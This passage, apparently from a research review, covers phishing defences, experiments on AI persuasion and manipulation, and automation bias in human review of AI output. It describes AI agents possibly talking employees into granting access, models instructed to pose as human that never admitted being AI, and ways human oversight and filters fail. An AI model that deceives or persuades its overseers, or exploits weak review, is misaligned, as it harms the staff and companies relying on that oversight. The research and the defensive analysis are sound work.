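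Real clicks are not fully independent, because the same message may be convincing or unconvincing to everyone. If half of an attacker's messages fool nobody and the other half fool 4% of recipients, the average is still 2%, but at least one of the 100 employees clicks in only 49% of campaigns. This helps the defender less than it seems to, because the attacker can try again with a different message. Personalised emails also make clicks more independent, because one unconvincing message no longer makes the whole campaign fail.

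A click does not always lead to a breach, either. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, 73% of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action. That figure is somewhat too high, because the company could not separately count people who only opened an attachment. Taken at face value, it would turn a 2% chance of clicking into about a 1.5% chance of a dangerous action, and the chance that at least one of 100 employees takes such an action would still be 77%.

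### Employees who raise the alarm

Having many employees helps defenders too, because a security team may need only one of them to report a message. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues added a reporting button to its email program, and staff used it at a steady rate for all 15 months. About 68% of the reports were correct, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. Although 21,000 people could report emails, software sorted the reports first, so security staff had to judge only about one and a half emails a day by hand. In the last five months, the reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns with nearly 29,000 emails.

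About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it. Assuming again that people act independently, the chance of at least one report within five minutes is between 55% and 92%. Within half an hour, it is above 90% even if only 8 employees would report the email. These are estimates because the company sent its mock emails at random times and never tested a campaign that reached everyone at once.

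After the first report, the security team can delete the message from other mailboxes, block the link and reset the passwords of anyone who clicked. This defence suits human nature better than training does, because it relies on the most alert employees and still works when others make mistakes. It should also work relatively well at AI companies if their staff resemble the trial's frequent computer users, who reported 22% of the mock emails they received, compared with 7.6% for staff who mainly used one specialised program. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email also reported more, so a quick reply from the security team seems worthwhile.

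Personalised phishing weakens this defence, because a report about one email may not help find the others. The emails in Braunschweig reused a small set of senders, so a filter could have caught the rest after the first report, but a careful attacker would vary the senders. People may also report personalised emails less often. Francia and colleagues found that, among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the message fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personal, while more would just delete it. When attackers deceive one chosen engineer, as they did at Binance, no colleague sees the message.

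### Why login matters more than training

Even a report within five minutes can be too late, because a thief can use a stolen password in seconds. With phishing-resistant login, a stolen password isn't enough to get in. The employee usually needs a physical security key, a small device that stores a secret and never reveals it. When the employee logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key signs the challenge together with the site's address. A signature made for a fake address doesn't work on the real site, so an attacker can't use it to log in even if the employee is fooled.

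Codes sent by text message don't offer this protection, because an employee can type one into a fake page and the attacker can pass it on to the real site. Password managers offer some of it because they fill in a password only at the correct address, but a determined user can still copy the password into a fake page by hand.

This approach protects a company much better than training when an attacker can target many employees. Suppose again that 100 employees each have a 2% chance of giving a password to a fake site, which gives the attacker an 87% chance of getting at least one. Training that cut each person's chance by a sixth, roughly equivalent to a 1.7-point drop from a 10% click rate, would lower this to 81%. If 95 employees used security keys and the other five still relied on passwords, the chance of a usable stolen password would fall to about 10%. That remaining risk comes from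 the five exceptions, so a company should be strict about allowing them. If all 100 used keys, the chance would be close to zero, even if some employees were careless.

Ho and colleagues also think technical measures like these are probably a better investment than training, although they note that security keys have practical drawbacks. None of the trials tested the keys, so the argument for them rests on how they work rather than on measured results. The argument is still fairly strong, because a key checks the site's address every time, which people don't do. The weak point is likely to be exceptions to the key requirement. For example, an attacker may call the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a key and ask for another way to log in.

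Security keys also don't stop malicious downloads, employees sending confidential files to the wrong person, or the misuse of stolen API keys, which work for anyone who has them. Companies can limit the damage from a stolen API key by restricting what each key can do and replacing keys often. For phishing in general, Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each account as little access as possible, separating parts of the network and opening risky files in a sandbox. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

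Training may still be useful for teaching people to report phishing. The San Diego trial measured only clicks, so it doesn't show whether training makes employees report phishing emails sooner. A company could test this by showing half its staff a one-minute guide to the report button and comparing how soon each half reports the next mock email.

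## Experiments: how far AI systems can persuade people

A phishing email usually has one chance to work. In a conversation, an AI system can answer objections and try another argument, so it may persuade people who would have deleted an email. Researchers have tested this mainly on political opinions and small donations, which is very different from persuading an engineer to grant access against the rules.

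### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation about it and then rate it again. The change alone can mislead, because people's answers shift a little whenever they answer the same question twice. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, which talks about something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference between them afterwards comes either from the persuasion or from chance. In its simplest form:

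persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

As an invented example, suppose both groups start at 40, the persuaded group ends at 55 and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 13 points rather than 15, because the control group also rose by 2. An average of 13 could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of the group moved by 52 and the rest did not move. The second would worry a security team more, since an attacker may need only one person.

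Participants lose nothing by typing a higher number, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. A donation is a harder test because the participant gives up money.

### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who held 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments covered ten UK policy questions, and a typical conversation in these lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

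| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | The tournament, about three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
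| 43 of these debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool showed the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

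In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, slightly more than three times as much. The June version of the paper gave the ratio as nearly three. The difference of about 15 pence is more reliable than the ratio, which is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

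The format favoured the AI, because the canvassers had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. They might do better face to face. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

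### Speed, volume and accuracy

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote short messages and waited about as long as a debater would. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and did no better than the coached debaters. This is strong evidence that speed and volume matter, but their effects can't be separated because the test changed both at once.

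More text leaves room for more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, which suggests that false claims helped too. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

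Persuasion doesn't have to be inaccurate. Some of the models made fewer errors than the human persuaders, while others made many more. But 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports researchers' warning that chatbots optimised for political persuasion may make more misleading claims. An honest company can choose an accurate model and check its output, but an attacker has no reason to care about errors as long as the target doesn't notice them.

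The evidence on personal tailoring is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which tailoring had only small effects. Personal details seem to matter more in phishing than in open arguments about policy, probably because they make a false sender look genuine.

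### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

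Treating one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The figure for covert persuasion is compatible with no effect at all. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.)

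These results agree closely with the experiments with debaters where the two studies measured the same thing, although they may seem to contradict each other. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, about 12% of the scale's length. The AI systems in the British experiments moved people by about 13 points out of 100.

The covert chatbot did worse partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject come up, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Still, the instruction raised the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If rarity were the only reason for the weaker result, the covert effect would therefore have been about half the open one, or 0.18 standard deviations. The actual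 effect was about a fifth of that.

The arguments were also weaker. The sentences that mentioned basic income typically totalled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, since people gave their opinion immediately after the open conversation, while the covert arguments could be weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving one was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the figure for everyone. This comparison is only suggestive because people's behaviour determined who was in the group.

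The open conversation is more relevant to an AI agent that asks an employee for wider access, because the agent brings up the subject itself. The covert experiment is more relevant to an assistant that plays down security rules while helping with other work. Its weak result is reassuring, though security may come up more often at work than basic income does in ordinary chats. Users were also slightly more likely to say that the covert chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

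### From opinions to security rules

These experiments don't show that an AI system could persuade an employee to break a security rule. Participants risked at most £1, while an employee might lose a job or cause a serious breach. Higher stakes should make people more careful, but an attacker can also exploit those stakes, for example by claiming that a system will fail unless the employee acts immediately.

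Training and clear rules should also help. Reasonable people disagree about public policy, so a good argument may deserve to change someone's mind, but an employee who knows never to share a password doesn't need to weigh arguments for sharing it. The danger is greater where the rules call for judgement, as when staff decide whether a customer qualifies for relaxed filters or whether a temporary bypass is justified. A reviewer can't easily check a long series of plausible technical claims, and the experiments suggest that many people would be swayed by claims they hadn't checked.

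Participants faced their persuader alone and answered straight away, whereas an employee can usually ask a colleague or wait until the next day. Attackers often insist that a request is urgent or confidential to prevent this. The persuasive effect fades over months, but that offers little protection because someone can grant access in seconds and the attacker may need it only once.

Other differences favour the attacker. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers, while staff may have used an internal assistant for months and come to trust it. As with phishing, the attacker may also need to persuade only one of many employees.

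Human attackers already talk employees into granting access. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes a campaign of phone calls that compromised dozens of organisations in 2025. Since AI systems can match or beat skilled people at persuasion by text, they could probably sometimes talk employees into granting access too. However, those callers succeeded by tricking their targets, and a system that is good at arguing about policy may not be good at impersonating the IT department.

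### Tests of compliance

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an investigation of romance scams, reports perhaps the closest experiment. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week, without knowing that one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked them to install an app. The AI persuaded ten people (46%) and the human partner persuaded four (18%). Before the Binance theft of October 2026, hackers posing as an employer made a similar request, telling an engineer to download a job assignment.

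The result is alarming but fragile, because six people account for the whole difference. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app. The apps were harmless, the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and no employer had forbidden installing them. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals.

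Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investment or food supplements, while a comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. The results show how far opinions and actions can diverge:

- On investments, participants who talked to the model were more likely to change their allocation and to stake bonus money on it.
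- On public policy, they were more likely to change their views and to agree to sign a petition, but not reliably more likely to donate.
- On supplements, the model changed some preferences but had no reliable effect on whether people paid for a trial or asked to consult an adviser.

Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, these versions used such tactics in 30% of their replies, compared with 9% for versions with only a hidden goal. Yet the instructions made no significant difference to the results in most comparisons. A filter for obvious manipulation could therefore miss conversations that are just as effective without it.

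*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people also obey an AI system that simply gives an order. In the experiment, 977 participants watched coins disappear one by one. They could stop the loss at any time and keep the remaining money, but obeying a pointless rule to wait for a signal cost them $1.20. When they believed ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% when they believed another person had. People who follow pointless rules may also follow a company's security policy, so this habit could protect the company as well as endanger it. The experiment didn't test what people do when an AI system's instruction conflicts with such a policy.

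People seem more sceptical of AI systems when the instruction is clearly wrong. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* reports four experiments with 1,701 people, who were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. An attacker's AI system might therefore be more persuasive if it posed as a person.

Voice makes such a pose more convincing. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a post about the study, frequent users of AI were no better than others at recognising an AI voice. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether people took the caller for a human or an AI. But judging a recording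 is easier than handling a live call at work, so these answers are a rough guide to how people would behave on one.

None of these experiments had an AI system ask security staff for something they were forbidden to give, and no such test seems to have been published. A company could run one as a security exercise, using harmless requests and staff who know that such exercises happen. It could have AI systems and human testers ask for the same exceptions, and count how often employees granted them, refused them or asked a colleague.

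### Disclosure, warnings and a second approver

Telling people that an AI system wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which policy messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, includes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated.

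Disclosure also depends on the system telling the truth. In the romance-scam study, researchers instructed three commercial models to play a human, then asked them whether they were AI. They repeated five versions of the question 20 times with each model, and no model ever admitted to being AI. Attackers will not require their agents to identify themselves, though an honest company can.

A warning about motives works better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that developers or users can prompt AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that such systems may present only one side. This roughly halved the change in opinion. Adding which side the AI would argue for made no significant further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, so a company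 could probably use it without putting staff off useful tools.

However, participants saw the warning just before the conversation, and an employee who read it in last year's training might not remember it. The warning also left half the effect in place. As a hypothetical example, if an AI system had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of 20 employees, halving that chance would lower the chance of persuading at least one of them only from 88% to 64%.

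A company could also limit how much its own AI agents can write. In the British experiments, short and slow messages reduced the AI's effect by about 30%. An agent requesting more access could fill in a brief form stating what it needs and why, instead of arguing for it in a chat. The experiments did not test such a form, and it would not protect against outsiders who contact staff directly.

None of these experiments measured the effect of requiring a second person's approval. In principle, this requirement could help far more than a warning, but it adds no protection if the second approver always trusts the first. An employee convinced by an AI system may even argue the system's case to the second approver. The second approver should therefore check the facts separately, for instance by calling the supposed requester on a known number, before hearing the first approver's reasons.

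## Controlled experiments: accepting wrong advice from AI systems

People often accept wrong answers from an AI system even when it doesn't try to persuade them. This matters because many organisations and laws count on human review to catch AI errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

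### Human review in the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people from biometric data, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

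These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems in a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows.

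Awareness of a bias may not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can't control how many cases an employer gives each reviewer per hour. It is also unclear how a regulator would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet settled when oversight counts as effective. The measures used in experiments could help settle this.

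### How researchers measure reliance

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, such as approving a code change because an AI system wrongly called it safe, and errors of omission, such as missing a flaw because the system didn't flag it. Omissions may be harder to prevent because the reviewer has no AI claim to disagree with. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on medical AI, hypothesizes that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe, but it doesn't measure how often they do so. Most of the experiments below test errors of commission.

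To measure reliance, researchers can ask people to answer alone, show them the AI system's answer and let them change their own. Two rates then describe what people did when the system disagreed with them:

correction rate = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers where the AI was right

retention rate = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers where the AI was wrong

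The technical names for these two rates are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Ideally both would be 100%. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it can rise while the retention rate falls.

Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 cases (the numbers here are invented). The reviewer's first answer is right in 700 and the AI's answer is right in 850. The company then redesigns the system to make its advice look more convincing, and the correction rate rises from 40% to 80% while the retention rate falls from 80% to 40%.

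| First answers | Cases | Right in the end, old design | Right in the end, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 840 |

The redesign raises accuracy from 78% to 84%, but the reviewer now gives in to 60 AI errors that they had at first avoided, up from 20. The gain from accepting correct advice outweighs this loss because the AI is right in 250 of the 350 disagreements. A more accurate AI system would be right in a larger share of disagreements, and overall accuracy would then hide an even larger fall in retention.

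### Physicians and cited sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical experiment from August 2026 that measured both rates. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases, first on their own. They then saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own, without being told when CORA was wrong.

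Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA had agreed with the physician's original, correct answer in six of those 23 cases, so its advice doesn't explain all of these errors.

The correction rate was 64.3% (110 of 171) and the retention rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). The physicians were not following CORA blindly, since that would have brought retention close to zero, but they gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA disputed.

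Both rates depended heavily on whether physicians thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought it had this support and in 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in only 34.8% of cases if they thought CORA's had support (8 of 23), compared with 92% if they didn't (23 of 25).

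This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because it is based on so few decisions. The same physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been both more generous to the citation and readier to switch. Randomly attaching good, irrelevant or no citations to the same answers would show how much the citations contribute. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from reconsidering alone.

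Trusting a well-supported answer is usually sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But a cited passage can be about the right disease and still not establish the answer, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. An attacker who wanted a reviewer to accept a false claim could presumably add a relevant-looking source to it.

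### Time pressure and experience

Reviewers may rely more on an AI system when they are in a hurry. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. In each round they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

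With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert followed the AI from the right side to the wrong side of the threshold at which a doctor would have to decide. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side.

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI was right. The share must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI wrong. But the AI may not have caused all of these changes. People who estimate the same image twice will sometimes go from a right answer to a wrong one without any advice, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

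Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, with 19 in 280 assessments in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but with so few cases this could easily be chance. The evidence that experts relied on the AI more under pressure is firmer. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliance = distance from first to final estimate ÷ (distance from first to final estimate + distance from final estimate to AI's estimate)

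An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident when using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of careful checking.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures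 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the damage, because correct suggestions may have raised the first figure above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

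### When rejecting the advice takes more work

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so required extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, which are more complicated.

Participants used tables from company reports to judge whether figures for greenhouse gas emissions were correct. The figures were presented as an AI's suggestions, but the researchers had written them. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the researchers found no difference after adjusting for personal characteristics.

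The extra work therefore made people accept more suggestions of every kind. This is harmless if all mistakes matter equally, but not if the reviewer's main job is to stop dangerous errors. A company can reduce the problem by making it as easy to reject an AI system's work as to approve it. Beck and colleagues suggest asking one group to find errors and another to correct them.

People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. This is only a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude questions. The finding is still a concern for AI companies, whose staff probably like the technology more than most people do. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, although a larger one might have.

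The type of error mattered more than any of these factors. Participants caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Some apparent over-reliance may therefore be a lack of knowledge. The experiment can't separate the two because it had no group that worked without suggestions.

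Experts doing their usual work may be less easily misled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing realistic tasks. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker effects than the other six, several of which used online workers with no stake in the result.

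Reviewers can be more critical of an AI system than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who gave a second opinion after either an AI system or another person had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

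### Do explanations help?

Explanations should let people see why an answer is wrong, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI system that was right 75% of the time gave them advice based on photographs and technical details. Participants didn't answer on their own before seeing the advice, so the study measured how often they accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

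A short explanation raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. People accepted correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) and rejected wrong advice about as often (37.7%, compared with 40.0%). Other participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details. This made them accept correct advice more often too, but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%).

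People given both features had an accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the overall advice. But they rejected 35.4% of wrong advice, while the other group rejected 43.8%. As in the invented example above, better average results hid weaker protection against the system's errors. The separate conclusions changed people's behaviour only when those conclusions agreed with each other. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign of correctness, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't indicate correctness.

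Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking took less effort than doing the task. For example, a reviewer can quickly verify a claim that a line of code deletes a file, but a general argument that a program is safe may take as long to check as the program itself. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove this harm.

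Evidence is mixed on whether people accept fewer wrong answers when an AI system admits doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, includes expressing uncertainty in its list of methods that had no effect.

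### Deciding first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar interruptions cognitive forcing. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three forcing methods failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

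In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians always answered before seeing CORA's advice, yet they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the advice contradicted. Answering first can't stop people from changing their minds afterwards. Its main value may be the record of unaided answers, which a company can use to calculate how often its reviewers keep a right answer when the AI disagrees.

The design of a forcing method seems to matter only modestly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several methods among people checking AI-written plans and drafts. Over-reliance differed significantly only between the best and the worst method, with an effect size of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

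The biggest drawback of requiring unaided answers is the extra time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. If an unaided judgement takes ten minutes and a quick check of the AI's answer takes two, 100 cases need nearly 17 hours instead of just over three. A company could limit the extra time by requiring unaided answers only for the most dangerous decisions and a random sample of the others.

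### Warnings and training

A warning works for a short time at best. In the persuasion experiments, the warning that weakened AI systems' arguments came immediately before the conversation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, suggests that vigilance fades quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they give reason to doubt that Article 14's requirement of awareness will help much by itself. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and learning the result of one round did not correct their confidence in the next.

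General training about AI also has a weak record. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system's flawed suggestions made clinicians less accurate even though they had received such training. Training in the subject itself may help more, since Beck and colleagues' participants did worst on errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. But it costs more, and experts are scarce.

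*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company could use the time saved to have each case checked more thoroughly. It could also give reviewers more cases, and then their extra confidence would be a drawback.

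### When it is rational to follow the system

One objection to this research is that it is rational to follow a system more accurate than oneself, and several of the experiments support this objection. Mishra and colleagues' AI was right 75% of the time, so participants who always followed it would have been more accurate than every group in the study. Participants overrode its advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the physicians' decisions, while the physicians were right in 82.6% with its help.

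Pride or embarrassment can lead people to reject AI advice that is usually right. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which one treatment made people follow an AI system less often. Participants knew the system was 85% accurate, yet they replaced some of its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points to 78.2%.

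The objection holds if all errors do equal harm and people can't tell which answers are wrong. It is weaker if some errors are much worse than others. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong in a particular case, given everything the reviewer can see. Let *L* be the harm of letting a wrong answer through and *F* the harm of rejecting a right one. Rejecting the answer does less expected harm when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when:

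*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*)

If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject an answer only when it is more likely wrong than right. If accepting a wrong answer is 99 times as harmful, the reviewer should reject any answer with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who sees a 5% chance that an action would disable a safeguard should then stop it, even though the AI is probably right.

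Average accuracy is a particularly bad measure of review meant to catch a rare, serious error. Suppose an AI system approves 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. A reviewer who always agrees is right 99.9% of the time but never stops the dangerous action. Another reviewer has an 80% chance of stopping it but needlessly blocks 2% of the safe actions, or about 20. The second reviewer is right only about 98% of the time, but does less harm overall if the dangerous action is more than 25 times as harmful as a needless block.

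That argument requires reviewers who can tell good advice from bad. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, participants who had neither extra feature rejected 43.8% of wrong advice and 32.2% of right advice. At those rates, a company would have to accept about 320 needless blocks for a 44% chance of stopping the one dangerous action. Review would be worthwhile only if that action were more than about 730 times as harmful as a needless block. It may be better to drop review of routine decisions with small consequences and give reviewers more time for the few decisions that could cause serious harm.

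An AI system's record on ordinary cases is also weak evidence of how it will perform on cases that an attacker has chosen. If a filter wrongly passes one request in 10,000, an attacker who finds that request can send it every day. A reviewer who trusts the filter because of its record will approve the request each time.

### Errors too rare to notice

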